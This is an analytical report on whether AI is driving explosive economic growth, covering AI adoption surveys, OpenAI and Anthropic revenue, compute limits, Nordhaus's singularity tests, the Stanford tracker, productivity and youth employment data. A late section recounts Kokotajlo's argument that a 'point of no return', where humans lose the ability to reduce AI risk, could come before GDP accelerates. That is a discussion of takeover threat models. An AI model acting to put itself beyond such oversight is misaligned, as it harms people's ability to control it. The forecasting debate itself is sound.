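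The latest readings have a similar problem. Since 19 October the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", to comply with an executive order. In the first survey with the new wording, the share answering yes fell to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among businesses that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. In the next survey, 25.0% answered yes, so adoption probably hasn't stalled.

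Firms' plans may give some warning of a sharper change. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Those expectations were about right, though slightly low. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that plans from the start of 2025 also matched what firms did by June.

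Other measures show much higher levels of AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations. Those businesses had all been through Goldman Sachs's training programme, so they are not very typical of small businesses.

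Much of this use is shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. This is what we would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

User counts have less room left to rise. OpenAI said in August that its products reached more than a billion people a week, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). The world has about eight billion people, so OpenAI's user count can double at most three more times, however good the models get.

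### What customers pay

Revenue reflects how heavily AI is used as well as how widely, since a firm that uses it ten times as much usually pays more. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. It is still easy to misread, because companies often quote a run rate, or annualised revenue, which is typically one month's sales multiplied by 12. OpenAI's version adds active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage.

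In September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. The Financial Times then saw documents that put it close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure included gross sales through partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) instead attributes the gap to investors who heard that revenue had grown 70% and applied this to an August figure of $40 billion, although the growth must have started from a lower base. A 70% rise to $50 billion would start from about $29 billion.

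The remaining OpenAI figures are also unaudited. The company had $21.4 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025 and $25 billion two months later, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* (2026), which cites The Information. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said publicly that it reached about $50 billion by the end of September. Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal that it was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's own outlook for the quarter, and blamed a lacklustre new model, GPT-6.2. The Journal's report appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, but they are hard to reconcile with explosive growth in demand.

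Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence because companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, and auditors check the annual accounts, though not usually the quarterly ones. The table combines annual and half-year figures from *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (Financial Express, 2026) with quarterly figures from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Figures for the two quarters that neither source lists were calculated by subtraction.

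| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | – |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | about 45% | 5.6 months |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 133% | 2.5 months |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | 2.3 months |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | 5.4 months |

In July, the figures in this table showed doubling times shrinking from quarter to quarter, as they would in an explosion. By October, the growth rate was roughly back to its level of a year earlier. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic says that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and without them growth would have been about 52%.

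Revenue has grown very fast, but its yearly growth rate has not clearly risen. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, so it rose 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold. If the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, this year's rise will be about 10.9-fold.

Annualising a short burst of growth can make it sound larger than it was. InterCapital (2026) reports that Amodei told CNBC the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter alone, but it also gives run rates of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion early in the second quarter. Revenue roughly tripled in three months. Four triplings in a row would make 81-fold growth in a year, but they did not happen.

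Most of the growth seems to come from existing customers. In September, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. The Census Bureau counts such a firm as one AI user in both years. Wide, shallow use across the economy is therefore compatible with very deep use at a few companies. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue.

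### How a total can accelerate when its parts do not

In the spring of 2026, Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total's growth would have sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth rate had risen.

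Suppose OpenAI starts with $6 billion and always grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with $1 billion and always grows tenfold.

| End of year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion | – |
| 1 | $21 billion | $10 billion | $31 billion | 4.4-fold |
| 2 | $73.5 billion | $100 billion | $173.5 billion | 5.6-fold |
| 3 | $257 billion | $1,000 billion | $1,257 billion | 7.2-fold |

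The total's growth rises every year, although neither company's growth does. It is the average of the two companies' growth, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. In the first year, it is 6/7 × 3.5 + 1/7 × 10, or about 4.4. As Anthropic's share approaches 100%, the total's growth levels off near 10.

Actual revenue growth has been close to the example. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $30 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of the following September, OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four was $68 billion. The total of $118 billion implies roughly sixfold annual growth, compared with 5.6-fold in the second year of the example. The comparison is rough because the companies count sales differently, but the shift in their shares of combined revenue could account for nearly all of the apparent acceleration.

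Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year once it could no longer take market share, or slow to OpenAI's pace. Its 47% growth in the third quarter suggests slowing, since that rate compounds to about 4.6-fold a year. One quarter is not enough to be sure, particularly when the company may have had too few chips to meet demand.

### Chips, power and prices

Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has about $895 billion of commitments, substantially all for computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI has around $750 billion by the end of the decade. The total is about 14 times their current combined annual revenue. Two more years of threefold growth would bring that revenue above $1 trillion a year, so the plans depend on continued fast growth but not on explosive growth. The companies have also yet to spend the committed money, and it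 may get harder to raise. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) describes growing nervousness among investors, and OpenAI recently cut the size of its latest funding round.

Physical supply is a firmer limit. Chip and memory factories take years to build, and a finished data centre can't run until it has a grid connection or its own generators. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. Its annualised revenue grew from $6 billion to just over $20 billion, so it earned roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. If capacity keeps tripling each year and that ratio holds, revenue will triple too. For revenue to grow tenfold a year instead, revenue per gigawatt would have to rise 3.3-fold each year, or 37-fold over three years.

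For about a year, Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its computing costs. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was 13 times that of a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure expenses were 4.3 times as high, so each dollar spent on computing brought in three times as much revenue. Better software may have let each chip serve more customers. Anthropic may also have moved chips from research to serving customers, which it can't keep doing. The trend turned in the third quarter, when its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because it was buying expensive computing on short contracts.

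The rental price of chips could show whether demand is growing faster than supply. Todd notes that this price used to fall about 30% a year, then rose 30% in four months in early 2026. If AI could do a person's job, he expects the price to climb towards office wages, about $50 an hour. He puts the rent of an H100, a common Nvidia chip, at about $2 an hour and thinks it can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If each could replace a person, the chip would be worth up to $500 an hour. A long climb in that direction would be strong evidence that AI's work had become far more valuable, but a memory shortage alone could cause a 30% rise. Anthropic said in November that short-term computing cost it significantly more than long-term deals, which may reflect scarcity, though short contracts often cost more anyway.

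None of these supply figures can rule out a software explosion. A laboratory whose algorithms became twice as efficient every month would still have the same chips and grid connection, so its power capacity would grow as slowly as everyone else's. The supply of chips and power does limit how much AI work the world can buy at a given level of efficiency, and therefore how quickly an explosion in the laboratory could spread through the economy.

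The price of a fixed level of performance comes closer to measuring software efficiency. Companies' price cuts are a poor guide to it. The $600 million that Anthropic gave up was only about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned that quarter, but customers also get more for their money when a better model sells at the same price. An outsider could pick a score, such as GPT-5's 150 on the ECI, and record each month the lowest price for running a model that reaches it. Dividing that price by the rental price of chips would remove the effect of chip scarcity, but not the effect of companies selling at a loss to win customers. If the resulting figure took less time to halve each time, that would be some of the best public evidence that software efficiency was accelerating.

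## What national economic statistics show

Adoption surveys, revenue and chip orders each cover one part of the economy. If AI is transforming the whole economy, official figures on output, productivity, wages and investment should eventually show it. The economist William Nordhaus worked out what to look for in them before ChatGPT was released.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used "economic singularity" to mean a boundary that advances in computing and AI might push the economy past. Beyond it, growth would keep accelerating as improvements spread from one industry to the next.

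Whether an economy can cross that boundary depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between machines and people. If σ is below 1, machines are of little use without people, and scarce labour eventually limits output. If σ is above 1, output can keep growing with a fixed workforce, and the owners of machines receive a rising share of income.

One of Nordhaus's simulations sets σ at 1.25, keeps the workforce constant and makes capital 10% more effective every year. As *Failed Singularity Model* points out, economic growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes.

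An economic singularity of this kind could build up for decades without a sharp break, as a simplified example shows. When σ is 1.25, each doubling of effective capital per worker multiplies the ratio of capital income to labour income by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Suppose capital initially receives 40% of income, and effective capital grows 10% a year while the workforce stays the same. Output grows 4% a year at first (0.4 × 10%). After about 73 years, effective capital has doubled ten times and the ratio has quadrupled. Capital then receives 73% of income, so the same 10% growth in capital raises output by 7.3% a year.

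Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy is approaching an economic singularity. The table lists them and shows which ones the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses in its Takeoff Tracker, the most complete attempt to keep such tests up to date.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Does the Stanford tracker use it? |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | No, because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret |
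| Productivity growth rises | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
| The capital stock rises relative to output | No, because the ratio could move either way |
| Computers and software make up more of the capital stock | Yes |
| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | Not yet, because regular estimates are hard to find |

Nordhaus concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". According to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion that lists the tests slightly differently, he found that productivity growth was slowing and the capital stock was falling relative to output. Capital's share of income was rising, as the theory predicts, but at that pace it would take about a century to approach 100%. Information capital would take even longer to dominate the capital stock.

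Such projections are weak evidence against an explosion, because in an explosion the pace would not stay the same. One participant in the forum discussion thought, based on the tests, that a singularity before 2100 was less likely than not, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. The Stanford lab also gives a reason to discount the result on capital and output. Companies might install a lot of machinery before it produces much, which would raise the ratio of capital to output. But once machines did nearly all the work and kept improving, each would produce more and more, and the ratio would fall.

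### The Takeoff Tracker

The lab introduced the tracker in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note published in June, and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It follows 12 American data series. The readings below come from the June and July editions of the tracker's page, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026).

| Indicator | June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral | Neutral |
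| Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth of labour productivity | Neutral | Neutral |
| Real interest rates | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Strong |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Neutral |
| Computing and communications equipment as a share of all business equipment | Mild | Mild |
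| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Strong | Strong |
| Growth of energy consumption | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Mild |

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, so it is the usual measure of an economy's efficiency.

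The two supply-chain measures count capital's income at suppliers as well as at the final producer. Suppose a computer sells for $100, of which the maker pays $20 in wages, keeps $30 for its owners and sends $50 to suppliers. If that $50 is eventually divided equally between workers and owners, capital receives $55 in total, a share of 55%. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid labour anywhere in the chain. The share for electronics has been flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet of that physical feedback loop.

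To grade each series, the lab converts shares into the logarithm of their odds, so that a share near 100% still has room to rise. It then fits a straight-line trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for runs of good and bad years. It simulates many possible paths after 2019, refitting the trend to simulated histories to account for error in the estimated trend, and compares a one-year average of the real data with the simulated averages. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations is graded as strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild, one between the 20th and 80th as neutral, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory.

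The two strong readings arise largely because the simulations hold each trend flat at its 2010 level. The lab chose this method because it wants to treat the persistence of an old trend as evidence. Suppose a share stood at 40% in 2010 and has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since the 1990s. By 2026 it would be 43.2%. If 95% of the simulations stayed below 42%, the tracker would call this strong evidence, even though the share was rising no faster than before. The lab's notes describe both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. The indicators fit Nordhaus's theory, but they don't show that AI has changed anything.

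Chance could also produce some of the milder signals. If all 12 series were still fluctuating around their 2010 levels, about 20% of them, or 2.4, should be in the mild or strong range. The July edition has six, or four without the two old trends. That is slightly more than chance would suggest, but several of the series overlap, so they don't count as separate evidence. Real interest rates moved up a category between the two editions, probably because they had been close to the cut-off, while the lab's description of them stayed the same.

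The lab found no decisive evidence of transformation in either edition of *Tracking the economic singularity*. In the June edition, Phil Trammell, an economist on the project, wrote that there was still little evidence of a rapid wave of automation. The lab said in July that a working paper on the method was forthcoming.

The tracker's grades can't distinguish rapid growth from explosive growth. For the output series, growth of 7% a year would probably count as strong evidence, and so would growth of 30%.

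### How far output is from explosive growth

Writers on this subject usually define explosive growth as at least 30% a year, about ten times the present growth rate of the world economy. Cotra has similarly defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast.

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This means output rose about 1.1% during the quarter and would grow 4.3% in a year if it kept up that pace.

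| Annual growth | Years for output to double | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | World economy now |
| 4.3% | 16.5 | United States, if the third quarter's rate lasted |
| 10% | 7.3 | China during its fastest decades |
| 19% | 4.0 | Christiano's four-year doubling |
| 30% | 2.6 | Usual bar for explosive growth |

Steady growth anywhere in the wide range between 4.3% and 30% a year would be rapid but not explosive. A rich country that grew 8% a year for a decade would do something no large rich country has done in modern times, and its growth would still be far below 30%.

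But self-reinforcing growth could stay below the 30% threshold for a long time. If annual growth started at 3% and the rate rose by a fifth each year, it would be only about 7.5% after five years and would take more than 12 years to reach 30%.

Quarterly figures are too erratic to reveal such a gradual rise. In mid-February 2026, forecasters were tracking growth of 3.7% for the fourth quarter of 2025, but the first official estimate, published days later, was 1.4%. The figure is now 0.2%, according to the chart in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Growth for the third quarter of 2026 has been revised up, from 3.4% to 4.3%. Revisions this large could hide an acceleration or create the appearance of one.

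AI is currently raising output, partly because companies are building data centres. RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026) quotes Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, who attributes the strong quarter partly to a "rampant AI boom" and expects growth to rely increasingly on capital spending. GDP counts a data centre when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later uses it productively, so the growth from construction would look the same if AI models never improved.

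### The dispute over productivity

Productivity is a better test, because it should rise when people get more done with AI. In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, claimed that this rise had begun. He estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Official statisticians had just cut their count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing, so each worker seemed to be producing more.

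Brynjolfsson explains the timing with a "J-curve". When a new technology arrives, firms first spend money on equipment, training and reorganisation, which raises costs before it raises output. Later they "harvest" the benefits, and measured productivity climbs. He thinks the United States is now entering this second phase, but said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

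The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026), published later that month, estimated that productivity grew only 1.9% in 2025, slightly below the long-run average. The fourth quarter may explain part of the difference from Brynjolfsson's estimate. If he measured growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 and used the 3.7% figure, replacing it with 0.2% would lower his estimate by about 0.9 points, to roughly 1.8%.

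The magazine also questioned whether the gap between output growth and employment growth was meaningful. Output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950. Tighter immigration policy can also raise average productivity by removing workers from less productive industries such as farming.

The Economist estimated how much AI could add to productivity growth by combining data on time use with results from experiments. The share of working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI makes those hours 15% to 30% more productive, the extra 1.6 points of working time add roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points to productivity growth. The magazine considers this estimate too generous because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. An extra half point would be a large change, since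 productivity growth is normally between 1% and 2%, but it would be very hard to detect in data that analysts disagree about by 0.8 points.

Newer figures don't clearly support either side. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the annualised rate for the latest quarter, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over the year to that quarter at 2.1%. GDP has been revised upward since the bureau published its preliminary figures, so yearly productivity growth will probably turn out a little higher, perhaps 2.3%.

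| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

These figures look like a step up that has lasted about seven years, with no further rise in the latest year. AI can't have caused the first part, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. It could have helped keep productivity growth high afterwards, as other causes such as the recovery from the pandemic faded. Brynjolfsson's own lab classed productivity growth as neutral in July.

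AI may be affecting some industries sooner than others. Ma reports that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics saw AI contributing heavily in information and communications technology, where output rose while employment fell. In manufacturing, productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the latest quarter. If AI is responsible for the national figure, productivity growth should have increased most since 2022 in the industries that use AI most. Comparing industries in this way, after allowing for each one's earlier trend, would be a much better test than looking at the national total.

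### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of AI in the job statistics is among people at the start of their careers. The Stanford lab uses data from the payroll company ADP to follow 25,000 firms. In November 2022, these firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupations the lab could identify. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by how much of their work AI could do, then compares employment in the fifth most exposed to AI with employment in the fifth least exposed.

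| Age group | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +1.1% a year | +2.0% a year |
| Aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% a year | +2.0% a year |

For the younger group, this difference adds up to a gap of about 18% between November 2022 and April 2026. In an August revision with more data, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the gap at 19% and reported no widespread displacement of workers. Young software developers and customer service staff are among those whose employment has fallen.

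How people use AI also seems to matter. Young workers' employment has fallen or grown more slowly in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but shows no clear pattern where they mostly work alongside it. This fits Nordhaus's mechanism, in which capital has to replace labour, not just help it. But the lab keeps only firms that were in its data for all five years, so it would miss young people who went to work for new companies.

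Other researchers have found much the same pattern but do not agree on the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists a study supporting its reading, in which Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in American firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar differences by age in Denmark, but the changes were unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work, which is common in many of the same occupations. Tucker found that early-career hiring dropped after ChatGPT appeared, but some of the decline may have started earlier.

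Brynjolfsson and his co-authors report that their result holds when they account for remote work and interest rates and exclude technology firms. The Danish finding is harder to reconcile with their result, since an effect of AI should be larger where firms use it more. But a firm may cut hiring before its staff use AI much, because it expects to need fewer junior workers.

Studies disagree less about total employment. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and overall employment, as did Eckhardt and Goldschlag. Johnston and Makridis, using data through 2024, found that employment rose in more exposed industries. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the Stanford sample, so they can have serious problems while the national job market looks normal.

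Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say the gap has widened since they first published, but a constant difference of nearly six points a year would also widen it. Quarterly figures would show whether it is widening faster than before, if the lab compared the same occupations each time.

### What interest rates reveal about expectations

Most of these statistics describe the past. Interest rates also depend on what people expect, so they could give an earlier warning. In 2025, Chow and colleagues formalised the argument that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. Borrowers would then have to offer them higher interest. A version of the rule in economics textbooks is:

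real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption

The real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, depends on expected growth, impatience and θ (theta). Impatience is the extra return people want simply for waiting, and θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

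If everyone were certain that growth would be 2% for five years and 30% for the next five, a ten-year bond should yield about 17%. If people thought this had only a one-in-ten chance and otherwise expected 2% throughout, the yield would be about 3.8%, compared with 3% if they ruled it out. The small chance adds less than a percentage point because extra money is worth little in the future where everyone is rich.

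The Stanford tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds. The yield is elevated but still within its historical range, so investors as a group clearly don't think explosive growth in the next few years is certain. It is much harder to rule out that they give it a 10% chance. Heavy government borrowing or companies competing for money to build data centres could also raise yields by a fraction of a percentage point.

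Fear of an AI catastrophe would also raise bond yields, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. A large jump in yields would therefore show that investors expected something dramatic, but not necessarily growth. The test measures investors' beliefs, which could be wrong, and someone who thinks AI researchers know more than bond traders will give it less weight.

### Does GDP move too late?

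Several years ago, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, argued that GDP is a poor guide to both the timing and the speed of an AI takeoff. In his view, the most important event is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would lead to both this point and faster economic growth, but through different capabilities and after different delays, so the point of no return could come before growth speeds up.

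He gives several reasons why it might come second. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which takes years. It also requires AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces. A system that costs $1 million a day to run would be far too expensive for office work, but a political faction might still pay for it. Governments or companies might also keep their best systems to themselves, so much of the capability would never reach the market. In one of his scenarios, AI research takes off while older inventions are still spreading, and world growth goes from 3% to 300% a year with no sustained period around 30%.

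His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was fairly clear which cultures would shape the modern world. World output did not visibly accelerate until long afterwards.

One critic replied that growth was already unusual by 1700 if you look at the right countries. Britain's population, a rough proxy for output when incomes changed slowly, grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the slower rate, sustained from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, would have multiplied the world's population about 4,000 times, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50 times. On this view, someone watching the leading countries would have had a warning from the statistics.

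Kokotajlo accepted that history supported him less than he had thought. But he doubted that people at the time could have recognised the change, because growth had also fluctuated in earlier centuries. As a modern equivalent, the critic described an American economy that doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, with observers sure of the new pattern only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo suggested that five years into that doubling, respectable economists could still be attributing the faster growth to catch-up and noise.

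The two of them turned out to agree that national statistics can confirm that the economy has changed, but only slowly, and that statistics showing no change reveal little about what is happening inside an AI company. Normal GDP growth is good evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but very weak evidence against METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before. Another participant suggested using the share prices of AI companies instead. Kokotajlo thought these were significantly better than world GDP, though with some of the same faults.

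### Gains that GDP does not count

Official statistics may also miss part of what AI produces. GDP counts what people pay for, so a free service can make them better off without raising GDP. If someone stops paying $200 for help with a tax return and asks a free chatbot instead, measured spending falls by $200 even if the advice is just as good. Nordhaus's sixth sign was growth in this unmeasured output. The Stanford lab hopes to count it through a project called GDP-B but has no regular estimates yet.

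Research inside AI companies is even harder to measure. Statisticians generally value the research a company does for itself by what it costs, since nobody sells it. If a laboratory spends the same amount as last year and discovers twice as much, its measured research output does not change. The national accounts therefore capture almost nothing of how much these companies discover, which is the most important quantity for the feedback hypothesis, until the discoveries lead to better products.

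Uncounted gains could easily hide a modest rise in growth, but they could not plausibly hide an explosion across the economy. If free AI services added uncounted value equal to 1% of GDP each year, true growth would be one percentage point higher than the official figure. That gap is larger than the whole rise in productivity growth since 2019. For true growth to be 30% while official growth was about 4%, people would have to receive uncounted benefits worth about a quarter of GDP in the first year and far more in the second.
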